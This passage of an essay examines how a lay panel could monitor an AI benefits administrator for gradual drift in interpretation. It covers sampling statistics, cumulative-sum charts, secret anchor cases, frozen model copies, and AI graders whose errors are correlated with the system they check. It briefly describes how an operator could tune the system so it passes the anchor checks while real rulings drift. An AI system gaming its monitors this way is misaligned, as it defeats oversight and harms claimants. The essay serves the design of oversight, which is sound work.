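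## Would sampled review notice a slow change in interpretation?

A panel that read only the AI administrator's current rulings would probably miss a slow change in interpretation. Each ruling can look acceptable even as the interpretation drifts, and 1,200 readings a year are too few to reveal a small shift in the totals. The panel would be much more likely to notice if someone kept old cases, or an old version of the system, to compare with the new rulings.

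### Why an AI system's reading might change

An unaltered AI model should keep interpreting a text in roughly the same way, but companies that supply models over the internet update them often. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a paper on managing such updates, points out that a provider can change a model, its safety policies or the machines that run it without changing the connection its customers use.

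Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, found changes of this kind using 225 eligibility questions, many about rules whose exceptions have exceptions. On 58 questions about construction insurance, GPT-5.4 scored 96.6 percent in March 2026 and 100 percent in April, with the same instructions. On 68 questions about an invented spacecraft law, Claude Opus 4.6 gave seven wrong answers in March and one in April. Both models improved, but neither change came with a new version number. The researchers sell a rival product that applies fixed rules, so they gain if AI models look unreliable. Still, an administrator that altered even 1 percent of its answers overnight would change 100,000 rulings a year.

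Switching to a different model can change rulings far more than amending the text it applies. In *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on historical Polish texts, five AI models applied one written definition of prejudice to the same 301 passages. One model found prejudice in 6.3 percent of them and another in 39.9 percent. Amending the definition moved no model's rate by more than 1.7 percentage points, although the amendment dealt mainly with a side issue, how to treat incomplete passages. Citizens who watched only for amendments to the founding text could miss the much larger effect of a change of model.

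The wording of the operator's instructions can matter too. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes in nine phrasings, for example asking "no or yes?" instead of "yes or no?". Slight changes in format could reverse a model's conclusion, and the models' answers agreed at best moderately with those of 1,338 people who had judged the same disputes. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked leading models of the time 500 questions from real cases and found that some models sometimes named a different winner when asked the identical question again, even with randomness set to zero.

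Other evidence suggests that models can read a legal text quite consistently. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a term in real contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Lay readers were right about half the time, lawyers 59 percent of the time and AI models 88 percent. Different models, with different instructions, kept giving the same answers. These models had a whole contract to work from, while Purushothama's had one definition and a short story, which may explain some of the difference. The models in the earlier experiments are also older than those an administrator would use.

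None of these experiments followed one system for years. They show that an AI model's interpretation can change suddenly, but not that it drifts steadily in one direction. Such drift might still occur if dozens of small updates each narrowed the interpretation a little, or if an administrator that consulted its own recent rulings treated each slightly narrower one as the norm for the next claimant.

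### Why each ruling looks acceptable

Suppose the administrator at first considers people "unable to work" if they cannot manage 20 hours a week. The limit then falls by an hour every four months, reaching 5 hours after five years. A warehouse worker who can manage 12 hours a week gets support in the first year, but an identical worker who applies late in the third year or afterwards is refused.

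Early in the fourth year, the panel reads a refusal of someone who can work 10 hours a week. Under a deferential standard of review, many members would accept it because such a person can plainly do some work, and the panel would record no error. A strict standard would catch the refusal if the members kept to their own idea of what "unable to work" means. But they might look at other recent rulings to see what is normal, and those from four months earlier differ by only one hour. If the members serve for a year, none of them has read a first-year ruling.

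A panel would probably miss a slow change in interpretation because nobody shows it the old ruling beside the new one. People may also tolerate a gradual decline more readily than a sudden one, but the evidence for this is shaky. *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009) reported that effect in experiments about unethical behaviour. Other researchers have since questioned data in some of Gino's work, and Many Co-Authors, a project that records who handled the data in papers she co-wrote, has a page on this one. In *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things* (Rose, Rose, Suh and colleagues, 2020), auditors judging executives' financial reporting did not react to whether misconduct had built up in small steps, which does not suggest that gradual change makes reviewers either less or more alert.

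### The panel's own standard

The reviewers may change as well as the administrator, as they did when the veterans' board loosened its test without saying so. Reviewers can also become stricter. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed AI models and vote for the better one, for a tie or for "both are bad". It analyzed only the 1.26 million votes, from May 2023 to August 2024, in which neither model had changed. The share of "both are bad" votes averaged about 17 percent, and for the same pair of models it rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. It rose in all 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, from 15.5 percent to 23.3 percent overall.

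The rise was no smaller when the researchers followed the same voters over time, so it did not come only from fussier new voters joining. The records leave out the text of the questions, so the researchers' controls may have missed voters asking harder ones. Rating a chatbot's answer is also very different from judging a ruling. But if a panel's standard shifted like this, it would report a rising error rate even if the administrator had not changed. If the panel relaxed its standard in step with the administrator, it would report a steady error rate while the meaning of "unable to work" narrowed.

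A reviewer's standard can also depend on how often errors turn up. People searching for rare targets, such as cancers on scans, usually become more reluctant to report one. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, a study of people looking for cancerous blood cells, cites research that also found the opposite, with people widening their idea of the target as it becomes rarer. The direction of the shift depends partly on whether people learn after each case if they were right. A lay panel would rarely learn that, and it might read 20 sound rulings for every wrong one.

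### Different claims, same reading

The totals can also change because the claims change. Engineers call this data drift. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes it from concept drift, a change in the right answer for a given case. A factory closure that brings in thousands of new claims is data drift. If home working allowed more people with bad backs to hold a job, that would be concept drift. Either could lower the administrator's grant rate without any change in how it read the text.

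Suppose the administrator grants 70 percent of claims from manual workers and 40 percent of claims from office workers, and each group makes half the claims. The overall grant rate is 55 percent. If office workers make 70 percent of the claims five years later, the overall rate falls to 49 percent, though the administrator treats both groups as before.

A shift in the mix of claims can also hide a real change in interpretation. If the administrator granted only 65 percent of manual workers' claims and 35 percent of office workers', but manual workers now made 70 percent of the claims, the overall grant rate would rise to 56 percent. A newspaper might then report that the administrator had become more generous, although it was granting a smaller share of claims from both groups.

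The panel can correct for this by weighting each group's rate by its first-year share. In the second example, this gives 50 percent, compared with the original 55. But the correction only accounts for recorded differences. If office workers' claims had become weaker for unrecorded reasons, the corrected rate would still fall.

### Comparing two periods

Suppose the panel did count drifted rulings as errors, perhaps by deciding each case itself before seeing the administrator's answer. It would still need a lot of readings to detect a rise from 5 percent to 7 percent, which would mean another 200,000 wrong rulings a year. Statisticians call the chance of detecting a real change the power of a comparison. For two periods with error rates p₁ and p₂, the number of readings needed in each is about:

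n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5 percent when nothing has changed, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting the assumed change at 80 percent. Detecting a rise from 5 to 7 percent then takes about 2,200 readings in each period, nearly two years of the panel's work on either side of the change. If the panel compared one half-year with the next, at 600 readings each, it would detect the rise about 31 percent of the time. Comparing full years raises the chance to 54 percent.

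Those figures assume that the whole rise happens between the two periods. If the error rate instead rose by half a point a year, comparing one year with the next would detect a change about 8 percent of the time, hardly more often than it would raise a false alarm. Fitting a straight line through all five years' results would have a 64 percent chance of showing a trend, but only after errors had been accumulating for five years.

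The panel is much less likely to notice drift that affects a single clause. A clause that governs 2 percent of rulings decides 200,000 claims a year, and the panel would read about 24 of them. If the administrator's grants under that clause fell from 50 percent to 30 percent, 40,000 more people would lose their claims each year. The panel would expect to see 12 grants in its 24 readings one year and seven the next, a drop that could easily happen by chance. It would detect the fall only about 30 percent of the time. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the panel would need about 90 readings in each period, and collecting each set would take nearly four years.

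Ho and colleagues suggest reading extra cases on legal issues that officials suspect of causing errors. If the panel used 300 of its 1,200 readings on this clause every year, it would almost certainly notice such a large fall. But someone would have to suspect the clause first, because a founding text might have 50 clauses of this size and the panel cannot read 300 rulings on each.

### A running total

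The panel could use a cumulative-sum control chart, a factory quality-control method that adds up small excesses over time, instead of comparing two periods. For example, a panel that reads 100 random rulings a month and usually finds five errors could use the chart to track small excesses over five.

The panel first chooses an allowance halfway between the normal error count and the count it wants to detect. For a rise from five errors to seven, the allowance is six. Each month the panel adds the number of errors to a running total and subtracts the allowance. If the total drops below zero, the panel resets it to zero so that a few good years cannot hide a later decline. When the total reaches a threshold, the panel raises an alarm.

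Suppose reviewers keep a running total, adding each month's errors minus 6 and never letting it fall below zero. If six months bring 7, 5, 8, 6, 9 and 7 errors, the total goes 1, 0, 2, 2, 5, 6. No single month is alarming, since nine or more errors would turn up about once every 16 months even if the true rate were still 5 percent. But with a threshold of 6, the total would trigger an alarm in the sixth month.

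A low threshold gives early warnings and more false ones. The table shows approximate averages.

| Alarm threshold | Time between false alarms, at a steady 5 percent | Time to detect a jump to 7 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | about 4 years | about 6 months |
| 8 | about 9 years | 7 or 8 months |
| 10 | about 19 years | 9 or 10 months |

The panel might accept a false alarm every four years, since it could respond simply by reading more rulings. But the table assumes that the panel knows the normal rate exactly. If the panel had estimated 5 percent from one year's readings and the true rate was 6, the total would set off alarms much more often even though nothing had changed. A gradual change also takes longer to detect than a jump. If the rate rose by half a point a year, the total would not tend to climb until the rate passed 6 percent, after two years. The chart also can't show whether the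 administrator or the panel has changed.

Repeating an ordinary statistical test every month is not a good substitute, because each test is another chance of a false alarm. In *Who Drifted*, a single-author preprint, Li (2026) repeated a standard test after every new score in streams where nothing changed, and it raised a false alarm in 75 percent of them. A method closely related to the running total kept false alarms within limits but detected a real shift towards leniency only 8 percent of the time.

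Li's alternative works like a betting game. An imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and keeps betting that the scores have changed, at odds that would be fair if they had not. If nothing has changed, the gambler has at most a one in 20 chance of reaching 20 dollars, no matter how often anyone checks, so reaching it is good evidence of a change. Li also found a monitor that pooled all subjects never detected a mild decline confined to one of them, while separate monitors for each subject did. A change in the interpretation of the clause that governs 2 percent of rulings would be just as hard to see in a pooled total.

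### Deciding the same cases again

The panel is poorly placed to notice a slow change in interpretation because it compares different claims in different years. Anchor cases avoid this problem. They are a fixed set of test cases that the administrator decides again at intervals, so a changed answer cannot come from a changed mix of claims. They also take the panel very little time, because nobody has to read the cases whose answers stay the same.

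Suppose an independent office writes 1,000 anchor cases about "unable to work". In the first year, the administrator refuses 400 of them. Four years later it refuses 430 of the same cases, having switched 45 from grant to refusal and 15 from refusal to grant. If the switches were random, they should split about evenly, and a split as uneven as 45 to 15 would happen less than once in 5,000 comparisons. With two separate samples of 1,000 claims, by contrast, a rise in the refusal rate from 40 to 43 percent could easily be due to chance. The panel could read all 60 switched cases in ten sitting days, and it might notice that most of the new refusals involved people who could work about 12 hours a week.

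Some models give different answers to identical questions, and this ordinary inconsistency could hide a small drift. The administrator should therefore decide each anchor case several times on each occasion, and the office should record how often the administrator refuses.

*RADE* (2026), a framework for managing AI systems, proposes a similar measure, the share of requests in a fixed set for which a new version of a system reaches a different type of outcome from the previous version. It also recommends using a second set of fresh cases. The comparison should also include the first version. If every monthly update changed the result in a different 0.5 percent of cases, no single update would look serious, but after five years the administrator would have changed its answer in 30 percent of them. The measure also misses a change in the reasons if the outcome stays the same. A refusal that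 once cited a medical report could come to depend on the claimant's age without anyone noticing.

In Li's experiments with AI models that score other systems' answers, the anchors were answers that people had already scored. When Li replaced the scoring model with a different version, the anchors revealed the change in all 60 runs. But that was a single abrupt switch in a scoring task, and a slow change in the interpretation of a legal text could take much longer to appear.

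Anchor cases lose their value if the administrator or its operator can identify them. An operator could adjust the system until it gave the old answers on the anchors while ordinary rulings kept drifting. An administrator trained on its own past rulings might also have memorized the anchors. The office should therefore keep the cases secret, submit them among ordinary claims with new names and dates, and replace perhaps a fifth of them each year. The administrator should decide the outgoing and incoming cases in the same month, so that the office can link the old series to the new one.

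Even a secret set of cases can only include facts its writers can imagine. If a new kind of job appeared in the fourth year, such as supervising delivery robots from bed for an hour a day, none of the original cases would show how the administrator treated people who could do it. Adding such a case then would reveal later changes, but there would be no first-year answer to compare it with.

### Old files and frozen versions

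The office could also take a random sample of real first-year files and have the current system decide them again. The operator could not tune the system to files that had not yet been chosen, and real files contain the bad scans and contradictory notes that invented cases tend to lack. The office would have to remove the original rulings first, or the administrator might copy them. But the sample would contain only the kinds of claims that people made in the first year.

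The reverse is to have a saved copy of the first-year system decide today's claims. Researchers have used this approach to test whether people's standards had changed. Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, asked whether reviewers at a machine-learning conference still gave higher scores to papers with elaborate vocabulary. The papers had changed between 2018 and 2025, so the reviewers' scores alone could not show whether their preferences had changed. Zheng compared them with reviews that one family of AI models wrote in early 2025, using the same instructions for papers from all eight years. The human reviewers' preference for complex words fell from +0.142 to −0.015, while the models' preference stayed almost the same, at +0.080 and +0.082. Zheng concluded that the human reviewers had changed.

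For the method to work, the frozen system must stay unchanged and judge the same cases, but it need not be right. A new mix of cases also must not push the two sets of judgements in opposite directions. Zheng tested this last condition but could not guarantee it.

The frozen copy would help the administrator explain the earlier changes in the grant rate for office workers. When the rate fell from 55 to 49 percent, the frozen copy would also have granted 49 percent of the new claims, so the panel would know that the drop came from a change in the claims rather than in the interpretation. When the rate rose to 56 percent, the frozen copy would have granted 61 percent, and the five-point gap would have shown that the current system's interpretation had become stricter. The office could run both systems on 10,000 claims and give the panel a random sample of the claims they decided differently.

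Keeping a frozen copy is difficult. If the administrator ran on a commercial model, the provider could update or withdraw that model, so the office would need its own copy of the model, the instructions, the documents the system consulted and the software that read the files. A copy that still used the provider's live connection might drift along with the administrator.

A frozen copy also keeps its original mistakes and does not reflect later changes in the law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three AI systems on 60 contract law cases. They scored between 80 and 100 percent on two sets of questions about established rules, but only 50 to 70 percent on ten that mostly concerned a 2018 amendment, and their errors suggested they were still applying the old law. If the public amended the founding text, a frozen copy would disagree with the current system because the law had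 changed. The office would have to freeze a new copy after each amendment and keep the old one for the clauses that had not changed.

### Reading old and new rulings blind

Anchor cases and frozen copies show that the administrator's answers have changed, but the panel still has to decide whether the change matters, and its own standard may have changed too. One remedy is to have the panel judge a mix of first-year and current rulings with the dates removed. Since the same people judge both sets at the same time, a gradual change in their standard cannot create a difference in how they judge the two.

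Asking the panel to compare rulings would work better still. The office could pair old and new rulings on nearly identical facts and ask which interprets the founding text more strictly. Chen and colleagues found that comparisons by Chatbot Arena's voters stayed stable even as their standards for an acceptable answer changed. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner was flat, while the share of "both are bad" votes kept rising. If the office's interpretation had not changed, the panel would pick the new ruling about half the time, and a split at least as lopsided as 65 to 35 in 100 pairs would occur only about once in 300 tries. Reading 100 pairs would take 33 sitting days.

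Good pairs would be hard to find under rarely used clauses. The administrator's writing style might reveal when a ruling was made, so the office should replace the original explanations with a short summary of the facts and the result. The panel would also read both rulings with today's understanding of the words, so members who had grown used to the narrow meaning might find the first-year ruling oddly generous. They could still detect drift by noticing that the two rulings differed, but their preference would not show which one fitted the text when the public adopted it.

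The office could measure the panel's drift by asking it to judge again some rulings that earlier panels had judged, without showing it their decisions. If a new panel objected to twice as many of those rulings as the earlier panels had, part of any rise in that year's error rate would come from the change in the panel's judgments. Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction. They estimated the monthly change in voters' strictness from some pairs of unchanged models and subtracted it from the results for other pairs. This reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

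### When the reading should change

A changed answer may be correct, and *RADE* treats it only as a reason to look at the case. The new reading might correct a first-year mistake, follow a court ruling or take account of jobs that people can now do from home. If the office always forced the administrator back to its earliest answers, the first-year reading would become permanent, although nobody had chosen it either and it came from how one version of one model happened to interpret the text.

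Human judges also change the meaning of legal words over time, often in small steps. But they do it in public, under their own names, and a higher court or a legislature can overrule them. When a software update narrows the interpretation of a word, no one has to defend the change as its author.

Arbel and Hoffman use the legal distinction between interpretation, which works out what the words mean, and construction, which supplies an answer when the words don't settle the question. They argue that AI models can turn much of construction into interpretation by predicting what the drafters would have written. Their models predicted hidden contract terms nearly perfectly when the terms were commercially normal, and were right about 60 percent of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. A founding text would be one of a kind, so the lower figure is probably the better guide. For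 a job nobody had imagined, there would be no hidden term to recover. Arbel and Hoffman suggest that courts treat such predictions as evidence that the parties can contest, which seems right here too.

A court, or whoever has the power to amend the text, should therefore decide whether to adopt a new reading. The lay panel could report the change and give its view of the ordinary meaning, and the operators could argue that the new reading was better. The court would then answer one question, such as whether a person who can manage 12 hours a week is unable to work, instead of reviewing 60 anchor cases one at a time. After the ruling, the office would update the official answers to the anchor cases and record the date and the reason.

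Courts could not hear every small change, so the office would need a threshold, perhaps a statistically clear shift under any one clause. The official answers would also need some authority of their own from the start. Before the administrator issued its first ruling, specialists and citizens could decide the anchor cases separately, and a court could settle any disagreements.

Until a court had ruled on a later change in interpretation, the administrator could apply the earlier reading to new claims, so that a warehouse worker who applied in the fifth year would get the same answer as one with the same back problem who applied in the first. If the drift had made the administrator more generous, however, this would mean refusing people it would have supported a month earlier. People already receiving support should keep it while the court decides.

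## Can AI tools let a panel check more?

The lay panel reads only 1,200 of the AI administrator's 10 million rulings a year because people read slowly. Another AI system could go through all of them and give the panel its results. How useful this is depends on how much of the panel's judgement the system takes over. It could sort the rulings so that people read one of each kind, summarise the file behind a ruling, or grade every ruling as right or wrong while people check a sample of the grades.

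### Sorting rulings into kinds

Sorting rulings into groups takes the least judgement away from the panel. A program turns the text of each ruling into a list of numbers, so that rulings on similar facts get similar lists, and then groups the rulings whose lists are close together. If it sorts the year's rulings into 1,200 groups, the panel could read one from each. Social Security's reviewers already look for patterns in groups of cases, though they usually start with a suspicion about a judge or a policy.

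Sorting helps most with rare mistakes that a random sample almost never includes. If the program grouped 100 refusals with the same mistake, the panel would read one of them in the first year. But the program can group rulings only by what is in their text. Refusals of people who tried a job and collapsed mention the job, so they would probably end up together. Refusals caused by swapping the day and the month look like any other refusal for a gap in the medical records, so the program would probably scatter them. Even in a well-chosen group, if one ruling in ten is wrong, reading a single ruling will miss the mistake nine times out of ten.

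If the panel reads one ruling from each group of similar rulings, it can't find the overall error rate by simply averaging the results, because a group of three million rulings would count as much as a group of 40. The panel could weight each ruling it reads by the size of its group, as it would for a targeted sample, but with only one ruling per group it would have no simple way to calculate a margin of error. It could calculate one if it read two randomly chosen rulings from each of 600 groups.

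Fixed checks are a cruder form of sorting. Ho and colleagues describe Insight, a Social Security tool that looks for more than 30 possible faults in a judge's draft decision. Some are simple, such as citing a regulation that does not exist. Others are contradictions, such as finding that a claimant can do a job ruled out by impairments listed in the same decision. Lay readers could confirm such faults by comparing two passages, but a ruling that consistently applied a bad interpretation would pass every check. Social Security found that using Insight was associated with faster work and fewer errors, but nobody had evaluated it rigorously.

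### Summaries and searches

A summary of the file takes away more judgement, because it determines what the panel knows about the case. If the summary gives the warehouse worker's lifting limit as 50 kilograms, a member can look up the page and find that the doctor wrote 5, but if it leaves out the doctor's note, the member has no reference to check. *Trusting the Tool*, a 2026 paper on how AI models use other software, cites recent work in which fluent AI help made people feel that they understood a great deal while they learned the least.

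A search tool is safer than a summary. Ho and colleagues suggest software that finds the most relevant records in a long file, much as lawyers search documents before a trial. If the panel searched the file for lifting limits, the tool would return both the doctor's note and the clerk's inaccurate copy. All twelve members could read the two pages in a couple of minutes and draw their own conclusions.

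The tool could still miss a page. The panel could find out how often by reading 20 complete files a year, at a day each, and comparing them with what the tool had returned. If the tool missed something important in one file in ten, the panel would have an 88 percent chance of finding at least one example. The check would take the place of 120 ordinary readings, a tenth of the panel's year.

### Grading every ruling

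The most ambitious use is to have a second AI model, the grader, mark all 10 million rulings as right or wrong. Its raw count would be unreliable because the grader makes mistakes too. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how a small set of human verdicts can correct a large set of machine predictions, building on methods that survey statisticians had long used. For the panel, the estimate is:

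estimate = share the grader flags in all rulings − (share the grader flags in the panel's sample − share the panel marks wrong in that sample)

The part in brackets measures how far the grader overcounts or undercounts errors. If the grader flagged 8 percent of all rulings and 8 percent of the sample, and the panel marked 5 percent of the sample wrong, the estimate would be 8 − (8 − 5), or 5 percent.

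Suppose the panel reads 1,200 random rulings and marks 60 of them, or 5 percent, as wrong. On the same rulings, the grader flags 18 that the panel passed and passes 18 that the panel marked wrong, a disagreement rate of 3 percent. The grader therefore also flags 60 in total, so the correction is zero. If it flags 5.2 percent of all 10 million rulings, the estimate is 5.2 percent, which suggests that the panel's sample happened to contain slightly too few bad rulings.

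The corrected estimate is also more precise. The uncertainty in the panel's own figure depends on the variance of its verdicts, which is 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.0475. The uncertainty in the corrected estimate depends almost entirely on the variance of the gap between grader and panel. That gap is +1 on 1.5 percent of rulings, −1 on another 1.5 percent and zero on the rest, so its variance is 0.03. The panel's 1,200 readings are then worth:

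1,200 × 0.0475 / 0.03 = 1,900 human readings alone

The margin of error falls from 1.2 percentage points to 1.0. The grader has saved the panel about seven months of reading. If the grader stayed this good, the panel's chance of detecting a year-on-year rise in the error rate from 5 to 7 percent would grow from 54 to about 74 percent.

The gain shrinks quickly as disagreement rises and disappears at 4.75 percent. Beyond that, the corrected estimate is less precise than the panel's own figure. *PPI++* (2023), a later version of the method, avoids this by multiplying the grader's contribution by a weight that falls towards zero when the grades are poor. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that for any fixed weight the estimate is right on average, even if the grader is biased. The table assumes that the panel marks 5 percent of rulings wrong and that disagreements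 split evenly. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance.

| Grader and panel disagree on | Kappa | 1,200 readings are worth, plain method | 1,200 readings are worth, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 0.89 | 5,700 | about 6,000 |
| 2 percent | 0.79 | 2,850 | about 3,200 |
| 3 percent | 0.68 | 1,900 | about 2,250 |
| 5 percent | 0.47 | 1,140 | about 1,550 |
| 8 percent | 0.16 | about 710 | about 1,230 |

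### What the correction depends on

The correction works only if the panel's sample is random, or if the panel knows each ruling's chance of selection and weights for it. If the panel in the example read only rulings that the grader had flagged, it would agree with 70 percent of the flags and conclude that 350,000 rulings were wrong. It would miss the other 150,000 wrong rulings, which the grader had passed. A sample of appealed rulings would mislead in a similar way.

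The grader must also be independent of the sample. If its developers trained it on the panel's 1,200 verdicts, it would match those verdicts unusually well and the correction would be too small. They could instead train it on the previous year's verdicts and then run one frozen version on all of the current year's rulings.

The method works even with a biased grader, because a sample of human ratings measures the bias. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) gives a constructed example in which a student tests whether a plain-writing mode improves an AI tool's feedback. The grader favours long answers, and plain writing makes answers shorter, so the grades show no benefit. After the student corrects the grades with a sample of human ratings, the mode turns out to help.

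The method needs accurate human verdicts because it treats them as the truth. If the panel wrongly flagged 5 percent of sound rulings, the grader would help estimate more precisely how many rulings the panel would have flagged if it had read all 10 million, but that estimate would still include the false alarms.

### How well do models grade legal work?

On general questions, AI graders can agree with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which used 1,994 items, the average kappa between two people was 0.80, and many models' agreement with people was within a few hundredths of that. Some results in law are also good. *LEXam* compared a group of AI graders with three experts on 50 exam answers. Whichever expert was left out, the AI group was closer than that expert to the average of the other two on 34 to 37 of the answers.

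*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) tested AI graders on 45 solutions to German law problems, each marked by three reviewers who didn't know who or what had written it. The main grader's pass or fail verdicts agreed with the reviewers' average at a kappa of 0.60. A grader with that kappa would make the citizen panel's 1,200 readings about as informative as 1,500 without it, or nearly 1,900 if the grader's verdicts were given the best weight. These figures are rough, because kappa also depends on how common errors are.

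The same experiment gives reason to doubt that the grader would do as well on an AI administrator's rulings. On solutions written by people, the main grader agreed with the problem setters' marks at least as closely as three of the five reviewers did. On solutions written by AI models, it did worse than all five. All six graders did worse on the AI-written solutions. These results are tentative because there were so few reviewers, but they are relevant because every ruling the panel checked would be AI-written.

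An AI grader's disagreements with people may not split evenly either. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of questions about statutes, an AI grader agreed with people on 88.3 percent of answers. It failed answers that people accepted in 10.8 percent of cases and passed answers that people rejected in only 0.9 percent. People rejected 28 percent of the answers, and at that error rate the grader would nearly double the value of human readings. It would help much less if errors were rare. If only 5 percent of rulings were wrong and the grader kept the same error rates, it would wrongly flag about 14 percent of all rulings. The panel's 1,200 readings would then be worth about 460 readings without the grader under the plain method, and about 1,500 with the best weight.

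Agreement was lower on whether a decision should stand, which is the question closest to the panel's. Four legal experts checked an AI grader on 50 appeal judgments in *AppellateGen* (2026), and the kappa for agreement on reversals was 0.45. Karp and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to mark the scripts from their Polish exam. It gave every script a higher score than the official examiners did and missed many of the legal weaknesses they had listed. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may be stricter.

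Several of these graders, including GPT-4o in the Polish test, could compare the answer with a correct solution. The administrator's rulings don't come with one. Specialists could write model answers for the anchor cases, but not for 10 million claims.

A reference answer does not settle every marking decision, as *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) found with the Thai bar exam. Three examiners and 26 AI models, small and large and from different companies, gave the same 15 answers marks out of ten under the same official rules. People and models largely agreed on the ten answers for which the rules were clear. The other five came from a question on which the rules did not say how to mark a correct conclusion that left out the decisive statute. Two examiners gave such answers 6 to 8 points and the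 third gave them 1 or 2. Twenty-two models scored in or near the majority's range, and none reproduced the third examiner's reading.

One question and three examiners are weak evidence for a general rule. Still, "unable to work" is the sort of phrase that leaves hard cases unsettled. If four of the twelve panel members read it more strictly than the other eight, a grader chosen for its agreement with the panel's overall verdicts would probably follow the majority's reading and miss the stricter one.

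### Do different models make the same mistakes?

A grader from a different company may not be an independent check on the administrator. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to the same multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with a third by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, the grades were too high for models weaker than the grader, because mistakes they shared with it counted as correct.

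A grader adds less when it makes the same mistakes as the administrator. Suppose it decides each claim itself, flags the ruling when it disagrees, and is wrong on 5 percent of claims, as often as the administrator. If their mistakes are unrelated and the grader's flags are given the best weight, the panel's 1,200 readings estimate the error rate as precisely as about 2,200 readings would without the grader. If half of the grader's mistakes are also the administrator's, the equivalent is about 1,550 readings. If all of them are, the grader never flags anything and adds nothing to the 1,200.

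The best of those results is already close to the limit. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that when the grader is no more capable than the system it grades, no correction method can cut the number of human verdicts needed by more than half. In their experiments the savings were "even more modest". A grader that worked by deciding the claims itself would have to be more accurate than the administrator to disagree with a perfect panel on only 3 percent of rulings. The public might then ask why the better system was not making the rulings. Grading could be easier than deciding, since the grader can read the ruling's reasons, but those reasons might also lead it to accept a wrong ruling.

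Adding more AI graders helps less than it seems. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the one most of 100 people chose. The models shared so many mistakes that they were worth only about 2.2 independent votes, and their majority verdict was barely more accurate than the best single model. On 51 of 1,000 items, all nine disagreed with the human majority. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten other graders were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

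Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so a few of the errors the models shared are probably defensible readings. This makes the result more relevant to the panel, because nine models could agree on what ordinary words mean and still differ from most people, and a lay panel exists to notice such differences.

*GPBam* (2026), however, cites a test on German exam scripts in which pooling three models improved agreement with expert marks by up to 0.15 on a kappa-like scale, compared with the best of the three. Averaging scores probably evens out differences in how strictly each model marks, but it cannot remove an error that all of them share.

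### Do people catch the machine's errors?

Some of the strongest evidence comes from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with AI suggestions. The suggestion was deliberately wrong in 12 of 40 cases. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of cases correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

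*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies in which people relied too much on a machine and four in which they did not. Over-reliance was strong among paid online workers with no stake in the task, and weak or absent among experts doing work like their own. Panel members would have a public duty and plenty of time but no expertise, so neither group is a good guide to how they would behave.

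For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 Americans to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly copied from company reports. People who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong objected less often and accepted more wrong figures. Participants sceptical of AI caught more errors, and a bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. A panel that had to write reasons only when it objected to a ruling would give its members the same incentive to approve. The simplest remedy is to ask for a short reason whether members approve or object.

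The correction would also be wrong if panel members relied on the grader. Suppose 5 percent of rulings are wrong and the grader marks only 2 percent wrong, with no false alarms. A panel that had not seen the grades would find the missing 3 percent in its sample and correct the estimate to 5 percent. If members instead saw the grades first and deferred to the grader on half of the rulings where they would have disagreed, they would mark 3.5 percent wrong, and the corrected estimate would be 3.5 percent with a margin of 0.7 points. That estimate leaves out about 150,000 wrong rulings, but it looks more precise than the first panel's because the grader and the panel disagree less.

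*Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied on AI less when they had to decide before seeing its recommendation. With prediction-powered inference, panel members never need to see the AI's grades. They can judge their 1,200 random rulings independently, and an outside office can compare their verdicts with the AI's afterwards.

### What the machine can cover

People who want machine help argue that no other reader will ever get through 10 million rulings. This is a good reason to use a grader for searching, because one that recognised a mistake affecting only 100 people could list all 100. It is a weaker reason to use one for measurement, since the grader in the example only cut the margin from 1.2 points to 1.0. If the grader flagged 5 percent of rulings, 1,000 officials handling 500 cases each would need a year to check them all, and in the example 30 percent of the flags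 would be false alarms.

The objection that a panel relying on a similar system checks very little is right about the mistakes that matter most. If the grader also took a failed attempt to work as proof of fitness, it would pass all 50,000 of those refusals and leave them off its list. The panel's random sample would still contain about six. The objection therefore rules out replacing the sample with a grader, but it is a much weaker argument against using both.

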